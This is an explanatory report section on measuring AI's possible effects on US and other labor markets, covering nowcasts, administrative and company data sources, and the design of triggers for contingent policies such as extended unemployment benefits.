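A nowcast can come close to the first official figure and still be a poor estimate of actual growth, as happened with GDPNow for the third quarter of 2026. GDPNow stood at 5.1 percent on September 17, well above other nowcasts (Chinn, 2026, *GDPNow Goes Gangbusters*). By late October it had fallen to about 3.2 percent (EconoTimes, 2026, *Horpedahl Puts U.S. Third-Quarter 2026 GDP Growth Near 3.2%*), close to the 3.4 percent in BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA then raised its estimate to 4.3 percent (Revell, 2026, *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter*).

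The economist Jeremy Horpedahl compared five forecasters with the latest growth figures for 14 quarters. The betting market Kalshi had the lowest average error, narrowly ahead of a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. The Atlanta and New York Fed models were closest in only two quarters between them. The St. Louis Fed's nowcast was closest in five quarters but had the highest average error, so several good results don't show that a model is reliable.

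The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's estimate of unemployment, which it began publishing in 2025, follows people into and out of work. Leaving aside those who enter or leave the labor force, the arithmetic is

next month's rate = *u* + *s*(1 − *u*) − *hu*

where *u* is the current unemployment rate, *s* is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs and become unemployed, and *h* is the share of unemployed people who find work. Suppose *u* is 4.4 percent, *s* is 2.1 percent and *h* is 45 percent. The rate barely changes. If *h* drops to 42 percent, unemployment rises to almost 4.6 percent in a month without a single extra layoff. This makes the approach useful for detecting the kind of hiring slowdown that AI might cause.

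The bank's estimate for September 2025 was only about 0.1 points too low, but one month is not enough to establish its typical error. The shutdown left no official October rate to compare with the bank's estimate for that month.

Forecasting a benchmark revision is easier in one respect, because most of the data behind it are already public. On August 27, 2026, Berger had nine of the twelve months of tax-based job counts that would determine the March 2026 revision. They showed more job growth than the monthly survey did, so Berger expected a small upward revision and thought another large cut was unlikely. The next day, BLS published a preliminary revision of −79,000 jobs. Berger was wrong about the direction but right that the revision would be small, and size matters more than direction for most policies.

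This revision could still become positive. Berger notes that preliminary estimates have usually been too low because later tax filings tend to raise the count. An increase like the 220,000 for March 2024 would make this revision positive, but one like the 49,000 for March 2025 would not. Berger also attributes the March 2025 error mainly to firms reporting different job numbers to the survey than on their tax filings. If so, the tax count may not always be the more accurate one.

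### Anticipating a Japanese survey with a recruiter's records

Company records often arrive sooner than official data but cover an unrepresentative group. Takada and Izumi (2025), in *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, tested whether reweighting could make such records useful. They tried to estimate the share of Japanese full-time job changers whose pay rose by more than 10 percent when they moved. The government publishes this figure twice a year with a delay of six to thirteen months.

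The researchers used records from Recruit Agent, Japan's largest private employment agency, which are available the next day. The agency handles less than 5 percent of job changes, and its clients are unusually young and educated. In the second half of 2018, their average age was about 31, compared with about 40 in the government survey, and 79 percent had degrees, compared with 35 percent.

The method has four steps:

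1. Forecast how many people changed jobs through each channel, such as advertisements or public job centers, and assume their characteristics match those in the survey a year earlier.
2. Give each agency record a weight so that the agency's clients resemble this estimated population.
3. Use the weighted records to train a model that predicts a pay rise from a person's age, education, industry and other characteristics, and apply it to the estimated population.
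4. Multiply the result by a constant, *β*, to correct for any remaining difference between the agency's clients and other job changers.

The weight in the second step is a ratio:

*w*(*x*) = share of all job changers with characteristics *x* ÷ share of agency clients with characteristics *x*

If education were the only characteristic, each graduate would get a weight of 0.35 ÷ 0.79, or 0.44, and each non-graduate 0.65 ÷ 0.21, or 3.1. Suppose 40 percent of graduates and 25 percent of non-graduates got a large pay rise. The overall share with a large rise would be 37 percent in the raw agency records and 30 percent after weighting. With many characteristics, estimating the two shares separately and dividing them can produce large errors, so Takada and Izumi used a technique that estimates the ratio directly.

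The method was tested on half-years from 2013 to 2018, using only survey data at least a year old. The baseline was the official figure from a year earlier, scaled by the change in the agency's own figure. This extrapolation had an average error of 2.55 percentage points. Reweighting alone cut the error to 1.82 points, and the best version with a prediction model cut it to 1.60.

The error of 1.60 somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because it comes from the best of twelve versions, whose errors ranged up to 2.00. Six of the twelve beat simple extrapolation by a statistically significant margin. The method could give Japanese officials a rough figure within days of the half-year's end, but it could not reliably detect a change of one percentage point.

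The study assumes that *β* stays constant, which is harder to defend if AI affects the agency's clients differently from other workers. If employers used AI to replace young graduates in office jobs, the agency's records could change far more than the national figure. The records also contain only people who found a job. If hiring collapsed and only the strongest candidates could still change jobs, the share with large pay rises might go up. The test ended four years before ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show how the method handles such a change.

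### What happens if AI breaks the patterns

Indicator-based nowcasts use relationships estimated from past data. Suppose an analyst has found that

monthly job growth = 50,000 × (annual GDP growth in percent − 1)

The nowcast predicts 50,000 new jobs a month when output grows 2 percent and 150,000 when it grows 4 percent. If AI then lets firms produce 4 percent more without hiring anyone, the nowcast will still be 150,000 when the true figure is zero. That error is larger than the 122,000-job change needed for statistical significance in the payroll survey, and it hides the effect of AI on hiring that officials are looking for.

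A factor model can fail in a similar way. Suppose output is two units above normal, hiring is two units below, and the model treats both series as equally sensitive and reliable. The deviations cancel, so the estimated factor stays at its normal level and the model attributes both deviations to noise. An official would see an ordinary economy while hiring was collapsing. Realtime Inequality's fixed profit shares create a related weakness.

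Recent figures could be mistaken for such a break. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while BLS now estimates that employers added only 3,000 jobs in September. But unemployment fell to 4.1 percent in October, which suggests that slower growth in the number of people seeking work explains part of the weak job growth. Brown attributes the output growth partly to AI investment. Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) reports a nowcast of 20.9 percent annualized growth in equipment investment. Spending on data centers can raise output without much hiring, so AI could weaken the usual link between growth and jobs before it replaces many workers.

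Statisticians can let the relationship change over time. In a *time-varying model*, the coefficient *b* in a bridge equation can drift:

*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

where *v* is a small change that the Kalman filter estimates from the latest errors. But the model can only adjust after the official figure arrives and reveals the error. Suppose it corrects a fifth of its latest error each quarter. A year after a single abrupt break, it would have removed 59 percent of the resulting error. If AI's effect kept growing, the model would never catch up. It would go on missing about 31 percent of the effect on the slow path, 49 percent on the medium path and 67 percent on the fast path. Correcting more of the error each time would help, but the nowcast would also react more to sampling error.

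Presenting an uncertain estimate with wider error bands is more honest. The New York Fed (2023) reintroduced its nowcast with a redesigned model that allows the size of shocks to vary. It had suspended the nowcast two years earlier, after the pandemic's extreme swings in output. But widening the band does not correct an estimate that is too high. It also delays action, because under the formula in the previous section, doubling the error makes a steady loss take four times as long to detect. And analysts usually base the bands on past errors, so the bands may be too narrow when the economy changes in a new way.

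Comparing separate nowcasts can reveal a break sooner. In the example above, an estimate based on output would show 150,000 new jobs a month, while one based on hiring and layoffs would show almost none. An official who saw only their average would miss the gap. The gap would be a reason to stop relying on the output-based estimate, though it would not prove that AI was responsible. A run of errors in one direction would be another reason. If misses were equally likely to be high or low, four overestimates in a row would happen only one time in 16.

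Direct measurement works even when the link between output and jobs changes. Payroll records can show that a firm has stopped hiring claims clerks, regardless of GDP. Correcting an incomplete count for missing records comes close to direct measurement, since it requires only that reporting delays stay predictable. But a direct count can mislead if the firms that supply it differ from the rest, and reweighting can correct only for recorded differences.

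## Getting data sooner from public records and companies

Governments can also use existing records that reach them sooner than survey results. *Administrative data* are records, such as benefit claims and tax filings, that government offices create when they run programs. *Private real-time data* are frequently updated figures from companies such as payroll processors, job sites and AI developers. Hardly anyone collects these records to measure the whole labor market, so each source leaves out some workers, and its totals can change when employment has not.

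### Public records

| Record | What it contains | Usable | Whom it misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment claims | New applications for benefits | 5 days after the week ends | Contractors, first-time job seekers, people who don't apply | Storms and holidays move the total |
| US layoff notices | Planned mass layoffs and closures | Up to 60 days before the layoff | Small employers, remote workers, contractors | Employers can cancel a layoff or split it up |
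| US state wage records | Each employee's employer and quarterly pay | 4 to 9 months after the quarter | Contractors | Most states record no occupation |
| British payroll-tax estimates | Everyone on a payroll, with pay | 2 to 3 weeks after the month | Self-employed people | Large revisions to the first estimate |
| Norwegian employer reports | Each employee's pay, hours and occupation | Within weeks | Self-employed people | Occupation codes can go out of date |

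If the claims clerk dismissed on September 9, 2026 applied for benefits that week, the Labor Department counted her application in the figures it published on September 17. The first jobs report to reflect her dismissal came out 50 days after those figures.

Many jobless people don't apply for unemployment benefits, and Beech cites a BLS estimate that in some years most didn't. Contractors and people without recent work usually can't get benefits, so claims would miss graduates who can't find a first job. Some eligible workers don't know they qualify, and some employers discourage claims to keep their taxes down.

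A gradual loss would also be hard to see among ordinary unemployment claims. On the medium path, AI removes another 160,000 jobs in the first year, or about 3,000 a week. If half of those losses were layoffs that led to claims, and the rest were jobs that employers never filled, weekly claims would rise by about 1,500. A little over 200,000 Americans file each week in calm periods, so the increase would be less than 1 percent.

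Layoff notices are the only source here that can arrive before the job loss. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. If the insurance company had dismissed 60 of the 150 people at one office on September 9, its notice would have been due by July 11, almost four months before the jobs report. Economists Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland collected notices from many states for *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*. They found that the number of workers covered tended to rise one or two months before unemployment claims did.

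Employers send the notices to state and local governments, and nobody forwards them to the federal government, so a national count requires gathering them state by state. An employer that lays off a few clerks at a time, or stops replacing those who leave, may never have to file a notice.

State wage records cover far more people but take much longer. If an employer dismisses a worker on January 5, she still has some pay in the first-quarter record, so her absence first shows in the record for April to June. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag puts the lag for the main published tables, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, at about three quarters, which is longer than Beech's figure for the linked federal data (LEHD). With a three-quarter lag, the job loss would appear around the end of the following March, almost 15 months after the dismissal.

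Tax records also give early notice of new businesses. Sahm (2025), in *Alternative Data and Monetary Policy*, notes that weekly applications for employer identification numbers reliably predict business formation in later quarters. These applications could improve BLS's model of business openings and closings. Many applicants never hire anyone, though, and AI could make that more common.

### Payroll taxes in Britain and registers in the Nordic countries

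British employers report each employee's pay to the tax authority on or before payday. The authority and the ONS use these reports to publish a monthly count of employees, usually by the middle of the next month. The count includes almost everyone on a payroll, so it has much less sampling error than Britain's household survey. It can show changes by age, region and industry, but not by occupation.

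Even so, the first estimate can be badly wrong, because statisticians have to estimate the data missing from late reports. They first estimated that the number of British employees fell by 109,000 in May 2025, then revised the fall to 25,000 a month later. The 84,000 difference was about 0.3 percent of British employees, and the same share of US jobs would be roughly 440,000. A government that acted on the first figure would have responded to a loss more than four times the revised estimate.

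Norway comes closest to filling the gap in occupational data. Since 2015, Norwegian employers have reported every employee's pay, hours and occupation each month. A fall in the number of young claims clerks could appear in this nearly complete count within weeks. Denmark also collects pay and hours monthly. Both countries give residents a personal number that statisticians can use to link work records to education, benefits and deaths. They could therefore check whether displaced workers were dying at higher rates, and they wouldn't need a special data-matching project to do it.

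These registers don't record who uses AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard had to survey Danish workers before they could use the country's pay records to study chatbots. An employer may also leave a clerk's old occupation code in place after AI has changed most of the clerk's work.

### Company data

| Source | What it records | Usable | Whom it misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | Pay and employment at client companies | A few days after the month | Government, and firms that use other processors | Clients join and leave |
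| Revelio Labs | Jobs listed on online professional profiles | About 2 days after the month | People without profiles | People update profiles late |
| Job postings | Online advertisements | Daily | Jobs filled by referral or promotion | Some employers don't intend to hire |
| Challenger layoff count | Job cuts that companies announce | Early the next month | Layoffs that nobody announces | Cuts may take months or never happen |
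| AI developers' reports | Tasks that users give to AI | When the company chooses | Users of other products | Use does not reveal the effect on jobs |

ADP's payroll data are valuable mainly for their size. ADP's employment report draws on weekly payrolls covering more than 26 million private-sector workers, about one in five, according to Hunt Scanlon's *January Hiring Tops Expectations, But Sharp Revisions Reveal Weakest Growth in Years*. Researchers can therefore examine groups too small for the household survey, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with young workers in exposed occupations. ADP also publishes a weekly estimate. On March 10, 2026, ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026) reported an average gain of 15,500 jobs a week over the four weeks to February 21, a lag of 17 days.

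Revelio publishes monthly estimates by occupation, which the official surveys can't produce reliably. But the estimates depend on profiles that people update when they choose, and someone who loses a job may leave it listed for months while looking for another.

Job postings can reveal a hiring slowdown before it affects employment. The National Labor Exchange, a database run by state workforce agencies and employers, collects them daily. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which *ghost postings*, advertisements for jobs the employer never intends to fill, made up 18 to 22 percent of online listings. If that share rose from 18 to 22 percent, genuine openings could fall by about 5 percent without changing the total number of postings. AI tools that write and post advertisements cheaply could make ghost postings more common.

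The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced layoffs and records the reasons companies give. Waller noted that it counted 108,000 in January 2026, the most for any January since 2009. US employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the count covers a small part of the total and can jump when two or three large companies announce layoffs.

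AI developers can see which tasks people use their products for. In 2025 Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude by task and by whether Claude does the work or assists the user. Goldschlag reports that the first study found that in 36 percent of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks. But the company can't tell from a conversation about bookkeeping whether the user is a bookkeeper, a student, or a shop owner who has just dismissed their bookkeeper.

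Much AI use is unrelated to work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers and academic colleagues, found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 to more than 70 percent. Goldschlag gives these percentages for work-related messages, which reverses the result. Measuring workplace AI use by total traffic would similarly count non-work use as work use.

### January 2026

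In early February 2026, company data suggested that US job growth had almost stopped. ADP estimated that private employers added 22,000 jobs in January, and Revelio estimated 3,000. BLS then published a first estimate of 172,000.

| Estimate of private job growth in January 2026 | Jobs | Distance from latest official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 3,000 | −177,000 |
| ADP | 22,000 | −158,000 |
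| BLS, first estimate (February) | 172,000 | −8,000 |
| BLS, second estimate (March) | 146,000 | −34,000 |
| BLS, third estimate (April) | 180,000 | 0 |

The March figure is in CME Group's *US: Employment Situation*, and the April figure is in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Current Employment Statistics*. The official first estimate was closest to the later official estimate, and ADP's was slightly closer than Revelio's. But that comparison favors BLS, because all three of its estimates come from the same survey and could share the same error.

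The benchmark will be a more independent test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects it to lower private employment in March 2026 by 178,000. BLS spreads the error evenly over twelve months, so the revision would cut January's gain by about 15,000, to about 165,000, which is still far above both private estimates. Because of this even spread, the benchmark can't show whether January itself was too high.

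Waller had suspected that the strong January figure was "more noise than signal." BLS did not revise away January's gain, but in April it estimated that private employers had cut 129,000 jobs in February. The average gain for the two months was only about 25,000 a month. ADP had reported a gain of 63,000 for February, according to StaffingHub, so its two-month average was about 42,000. ADP's figures did not show January's jump or February's fall, but their average was fairly close to BLS's.

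Revelio Labs' *Employment — March 2026* (2026) gives latest estimates of total job growth that average about 25,000 a month for June 2025 through January 2026. The official average for the same period was about 12,000 as of April. In October 2025, however, BLS recorded a loss of 140,000 jobs, driven by a fall of 153,000 in government employment, while Revelio estimated a loss of about 5,000. Government workers who left that month may have updated their online profiles earlier, later or not at all.

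Revelio revises its figures too. Its estimate of the change in total employment in January went from a loss of 13,300 jobs to a gain of 26,800, and then to a gain of 3,700. An official trying to detect a loss of 50,000 jobs a month would have learned little from any one of these numbers. Several months of private data are more useful, but waiting for them loses some of the time saved by getting each figure early.

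### How private data did in 2025

Private data gave a better warning in 2025. Economists from ADP, the investment company Vanguard and the bank JPMorgan Chase worked with two academics to test whether their companies' records could improve on official reports. Reuters' *Blend of private and official data would better guide the Fed* (2026) reports that an index combining payrolls, retirement accounts and checking accounts improved forecasts of both the first BLS job figure and the one published two months later. The index also improved forecasts of job growth six months ahead.

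ADP's figures had pointed to weakness from the spring of 2025, while the first BLS estimates for May and June still showed strong growth, most of which BLS later revised away. The researchers concluded that the Federal Reserve would likely have cut interest rates sooner if it had relied on the combined data. They suggest that private records work well because they include more small firms and lower-income workers than government surveys do.

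The companies supplying the data had an interest in showing that it was valuable, and the researchers chose the summer of 2025 as a case study after they knew how it had turned out. If the Federal Reserve had followed ADP equally closely in January 2026, it would have missed a large gain in jobs, although February's loss soon offset much of it. The broader improvement in forecasts is stronger evidence than either episode.

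In *Discussion Points on "Private Canaries"*, Paulson (2026), who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, called private and public data "complements, not substitutes." Paulson noted that only twelve recessions have occurred since 1950, so long public series are especially useful for recognizing one. The ADP series that Daly (2026) compared with the BLS count in *Private Canaries* starts in 2010 and includes only the pandemic recession.

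### Why company data can't replace official counts

A payroll processor knows how many people its clients employ, but to estimate national employment, it also needs figures for all other employers, which usually come from official data.

Suppose a payroll processor's clients employ 1 million of the country's 10 million retail workers, so it gives each of those workers a weight of 10. If its clients cut 5,000 jobs, it estimates a national loss of 50,000. If closures instead eliminate 500,000 jobs at shops that don't use the processor, its clients' payrolls stay the same, and so does its estimate of 10 million. The processor can correct the weight only when a new official count shows 9.5 million. If the government stopped counting, the error could last indefinitely.

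ADP rescales its series each year to the tax-based job count (QCEW) that BLS uses for its own benchmark. Revelio's total for March 2025, 159.2 million jobs, is too close to the official total to come from profiles alone, since many workers have no profile. Agreement between private and official totals is therefore partly a result of the method and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

Daly found a correlation of 0.98 between the ADP and BLS job totals, but both totals have grown by tens of millions since 2010, and two series that rise together for years will be highly correlated. Their first estimates for January 2026 differed by 150,000 jobs. That gap was the difference between a strong month and a weak one, but it was only about 0.1 percent of private employment and would hardly be visible on a chart of the totals.

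Selection bias is harder to correct than size. Firms that pay for a payroll service or list jobs online may be larger, newer or quicker to adopt AI than others in the same industry. If they replaced clerks with AI two years before their competitors, an estimate weighted by industry would at first overstate the national loss of clerical jobs. It would understate the loss if these firms were growing at their competitors' expense.

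A payroll processor's records also change when it gains or loses clients. If its clients employ 100,000 people and it wins new clients with another 3,000, its records grow by 3 percent without anyone being hired. Analysts can avoid this by comparing only the firms present in both months, but then they leave out new firms and firms that have closed, which BLS also has trouble measuring. A client that disappears may have gone out of business or moved to a cheaper processor.

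A short data series makes seasonal adjustment difficult. Shops hire every November and let people go every January, and an analyst with only two years of records can't easily tell a normal January from a bad one.

### Secrecy, interests and the risk that a series stops

Companies rarely publish their full methods or raw records. When ADP and BLS disagree, outsiders can read how BLS drew its sample and calculated its result, but they can't repeat ADP's calculation. Sahm warns that a central bank relying on private data becomes less accountable because only the bank and paying customers can check the evidence. Official statistics are free, but Marketplace's *Why private sector data can't replace US government data* (2025) reports that a university pays up to six figures for some databases.

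The companies may also care about what the figures show. An AI developer benefits from evidence that its product is widely used and might prefer not to publish evidence that it destroys jobs. An outplacement firm gets publicity when layoffs are high. Without falsifying anything, a developer can influence the figures by choosing which tasks to count as assistance, which customers to include and when to publish.

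A company can quickly end access to its data, as ADP did with the Federal Reserve. The Fed had used ADP's weekly records for years, and in late March 2020 they showed large job losses more than a month before the monthly jobs report did. ADP stopped supplying them in late August 2025, shortly after Fed Governor Christopher Waller cited them in a speech and about a month before the government shutdown interrupted official reports. ADP began publishing its weekly estimate that October, but the estimate is much less useful than the underlying records, which the Fed could break down as it wished.

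A government that plans to use a private company's data series to trigger payments should have a contract that guarantees access to the data, or a backup source. It should also keep testing the series against official counts, since the company's clients or methods can change at any time.

### The Opportunity Insights tracker

The most ambitious use of company data so far began in the spring of 2020. Opportunity Insights, a research group based at Harvard, persuaded payroll firms, card-data companies and a job-postings company to share records, and published the results on a free website. Raj Chetty, John Friedman, Michael Stepner and colleagues describe the method in *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19* (2020):

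1. Combine each company's records into totals by place, industry or income group, so that no customer is identifiable.
2. Look for sudden jumps caused by clients joining or leaving, and remove them.
3. Smooth out the differences between days of the week and adjust for the season.
4. Express each series as a change from January 2020, which hides the company's actual volume of business.
5. Compare the results with official statistics, and use the series that follow them well.

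Some of the resulting figures were only days old. They showed that affluent households had cut their spending most, especially on services such as restaurants, and that low-paid workers in affluent neighborhoods had then lost their jobs. Official national totals could not have shown that chain of events.

Researchers could also use the tracker to test policies almost as they happened. Colorado allowed many businesses to reopen on May 1, 2020, about two weeks before New Mexico did, but spending in the two states followed nearly the same path. Chetty and colleagues found that reopening orders generally had little effect, which suggested that people stayed home because they feared the virus, not because the law required it.

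In January 2021, weeks after the government sent payments of $600 a person, the researchers estimated that households earning more than $78,000 would spend only about $45 of each payment. Congress was already debating the next round of payments, so the speed mattered. But the card records did not include income, so the researchers inferred it from the typical income in each ZIP code. A poor family in a rich area therefore counted as rich. This method is good enough for comparing neighborhoods, but it provides much weaker evidence for setting an income limit on payments.

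The pandemic's economic effects were also unusually easy to detect. US payroll employment fell by about 14 percent in April 2020, so an error of 1 percent in a company's records hardly mattered. The same error would hide an AI effect of 0.1 percent, the starting point for the three illustrative paths. The system also depended on companies' goodwill, and some of its series later ended, including the one on small-business revenue.

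### Efforts to improve the data in 2026

The Federal Reserve has asked Chetty to help it do something similar. Warsh announced five task forces in June 2026, and Chetty leads the one on data with the economist Kevin Murphy and Doug McMillon, the former chief executive of Walmart. According to the Federal Reserve's *Data Sources* (2026), they are to evaluate new sources of information and ways to improve data gathering. Reuters reported that Warsh hoped to receive the task forces' recommendations by the end of the year. The data group had published none by early December.

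In August, acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling told Axios (*Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*) that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies that had agreed to share data with the Labor Department on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to grow. "The government does not have the data," he said. He promised to make the findings public.

The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which usually don't require a company to keep supplying data. They also cover only part of what researchers have asked for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) proposed linking AI developers' data on usage by occupation to employment and hiring records from companies such as ADP, LinkedIn and Indeed. The link is needed because usage data alone could show that AI was doing more bookkeeping, but not whether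 fewer people were working as bookkeepers.

Congress has pressed the statistical agencies as well. It attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget telling BLS to track job losses and gains from AI. In the spring, nine senators led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley asked for better data from three surveys. Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) sets out what that might involve:

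- **Household survey (CPS):** three monthly questions on whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Researchers could then compare users' jobs and pay with those of non-users.
- **National Longitudinal Survey of Youth:** questions for a new group of young people whom BLS will begin following in 2027. The agency is already testing the questionnaire, so there is little time to add any.
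- **Turnover survey (JOLTS):** the occupations and wages of people whom employers hire or lose.

Goldschlag would add questions to JOLTS about whether a firm uses AI and perhaps how many people it hired or let go as a result, because the survey already produces monthly results. The Foundation for American Innovation would leave it unchanged. Only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, and asking them about individual workers might lead some to stop responding. Even if they all cooperated, there would be too few businesses to produce reliable figures for most occupations.

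Both favor adding occupations to wage records, which cover nearly all employees. Washington State already requires employers to report occupation codes. The states run the records, so Congress would have to require the change, pay for it or offer standards that states could adopt. A House committee's draft for the 2027 budget recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards. As an alternative, Goldschlag suggests matching the occupations that people write on their federal tax returns to the existing wage records.

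Wage records with occupations would make the data much more detailed but only modestly more timely. With a nine-month lag, an effect on the fast path would almost triple before the figures appeared. A government worried about that path would need to have employers file monthly, as they do in Norway, or keep using private data for early warning and check it against wage records.

### Whether companies should have to report AI layoffs

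Senators Warner and Hawley introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter, along with jobs left unfilled because of AI and workers hired or retrained. Supporters argue that only employers have this information and that Congress can't prepare for job losses without it. A legal requirement would also cover companies that ignore voluntary surveys or lose interest in sharing data.

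*Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data* (Kertai, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes new reporting requirements. These include a New York bill under which employers would have to disclose their uses of AI and any effect on hiring. Kertai argues that AI usually changes people's tasks before it changes the number of jobs, so counting layoffs would miss its earliest effects. Company reports would also miss employees who use AI without telling their managers. Kertai would instead expand existing surveys of businesses and workers.

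That alternative depends on people answering, and Goldschlag puts the response rate to the Census Bureau's biweekly business survey, the main source on AI use, at only 10 to 15 percent. Kertai is right that a layoff count would show little about how work is changing, which is a reason to collect other data too. But her argument doesn't answer the supporters' point that voluntary surveys may not catch job losses in time.

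New York has tried compulsory reporting on a small scale. The state requires notice of smaller layoffs than federal law does, and in March 2025 it added a checkbox to the notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason for the layoff. By early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices, and none had ticked the box.

Employers may have left the box blank because AI caused no mass layoffs in New York, because checking it could attract bad publicity, or because AI was one of several reasons for the layoffs. By Challenger's count, US employers cited AI for about 55,000 announced job cuts in 2025. Most of those cuts may have been outside New York, so the count doesn't prove that anyone answered the form falsely. Still, a blank box is weak evidence that AI played no part in a layoff, and the form also doesn't cover jobs that an employer leaves unfilled.

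A reporting duty would be easier to enforce if it covered facts that an auditor could check. An insurer, for example, can report how many claims clerks it employs, how many it hired last quarter and how much it spends on AI. Researchers could estimate AI's effect by comparing many such reports, without relying on each company's explanation.

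## Setting the trigger for a contingent policy

A contingent policy needs a *trigger*, the measured value at which it takes effect. For example, lawmakers might decide that jobless workers will get thirteen extra weeks of benefits once unemployment reaches 5.5 percent. Setting the number in advance saves time, but only if the law also settles how to measure unemployment, who checks the figure and when the extra weeks stop.

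### Seven choices

In July 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and six colleagues introduced the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill to rewrite the triggers for extended unemployment benefits. One of the bill's triggers covers the whole country and addresses all seven choices a designer has to make.

| Choice | The bill's answer |
|---|---|
| Which measure | The unemployment rate, seasonally adjusted |
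| What threshold | 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average in the preceding 12 months |
| How much smoothing | A three-month average |
| Which vintage | Figures published before the end of the week in question |
| Who confirms it | BLS, in every monthly jobs report |
| What happens at once | Extended benefits start, at federal expense |
| What ends it | The average has fallen for two months, is below 5.5 percent, and is less than 1.5 points above its level at the start |

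The conditions for stopping differ from those for starting. If benefits stopped as soon as the average fell from 0.5 to 0.4 points above its low, a small sampling error could switch them off and on again. The bill also requires each benefit period to last at least thirteen weeks.

BLS would only have to do arithmetic that anyone could repeat. That matters because a trigger worth billions of dollars gives politicians another reason to pressure the agency, whose commissioner lost her job in 2025 over a revision.

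Even this bill leaves gaps. It specifies which vintage of the latest figures to use, but not which vintage of the earlier low, which BLS may have revised since. It also uses the latest three months with published data, which in December 2025 were August, September and November because the government shutdown had left no unemployment rate for October. A law should include a rule for missing months.

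### How much to smooth

Most triggers use an average of several months to reduce chance error. Averaging *k* months divides independent errors by √*k*, but it also adds delay. When a measure changes by the same amount every month, the average equals its value from (*k* − 1) ÷ 2 months ago.

Suppose monthly job growth over six months is 100,000, 90,000, 80,000, 70,000, 60,000 and 50,000. The average of the last three months is 60,000, which was the true figure one month ago. The six-month average is 75,000, which lags the true figure by two and a half months.

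The next table applies this to the monthly payroll count, which has a standard error of about 74,000 jobs. False alarms are the number of times chance error alone would set off the trigger in 100 checks made when employment is not changing.

| | One month | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 74,000 | 43,000 | 30,000 |
| Delay on a steady trend | None | 1 month | 2½ months |
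| False alarms, trigger at a loss of 100,000 a month | 9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| False alarms, trigger at a loss of 50,000 a month | 25 | 12 | 5 |

With the trigger at 100,000, a three-month average removes almost all the false alarms and adds one month of delay, and there is little reason to wait longer. With the trigger at 50,000, the six-month average is more useful. On the fast path, though, a six-month average of the number of missing jobs would be about a quarter below the current figure.

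Averaging helps less with the unemployment rate, because the household survey's overlapping samples make the errors in neighboring months related.

### Extended unemployment benefits

The United States has had a trigger for longer unemployment benefits since 1970. The Extended Benefits program, or EB, pays people who have used up their regular benefits, which last 26 weeks in most states. According to the Hawaii Department of Labor, a state must start EB when its *insured unemployment rate*, the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits, meets two conditions:

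- The rate has averaged at least 5 percent over the past 13 weeks.
- That average is at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

States can also adopt a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate. The rate's three-month average must reach 6.5 percent and be at least 10 percent above its level in the same months of either of the previous two years. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* explains that EB lasts 13 weeks or half as long as the state's regular benefits, whichever is shorter. States with the optional trigger can add up to seven weeks when unemployment is very high. At the page's last update, EB was not active in any state.

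EB can start quickly after a huge shock. Mass layoffs began in mid-March 2020. InsuranceNewsNet's *Notice of a Change in Status of the Extended Benefit (EB) Program* reports that California, Ohio and five other states met the conditions in the week ending April 25, and that benefits became payable from the week of May 10. If the insured rate jumps from 2 to 15 percent, its 13-week average rises by one point a week and reaches 5 percent in the third week. If the rate rises only to 6 percent, the average reaches 5 percent in the tenth week.

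In ordinary recessions EB has done much less. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution, concludes that it has provided little timely stimulus. One reason is that the insured rate leaves out everyone who isn't claiming regular benefits, including people who have used them up. The rate has been close to 1.2 percent nationally in recent years, so it would have to quadruple to reach the threshold. Apart from the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act*, Congress has usually dealt with this by passing temporary laws. *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (2021) found that EB needed ad hoc adjustments to work well in the Great Recession.

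The comparison with earlier years can also end EB while unemployment is still high. Suppose a state's insured rate rises from 3 to 6 percent and stays there. In the second year at 6 percent, the average of the previous two years is 4.5 percent, and 120 percent of that is 5.4 percent, so EB stays on. In the third year, the average is 6 percent and the threshold rises to 7.2 percent, so EB stops although the insured rate has not fallen. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, propose removing this look-back.

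The look-back would be especially harmful if AI permanently reduced the number of jobs. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that the program was built for temporary income losses, not structural change. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, argues for support that can adapt to either case. If job losses are short-lived, that support should insure incomes while helping people move to new work. If jobs become scarce across the economy, worries that generous benefits discourage work become less relevant.

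### The Sahm rule

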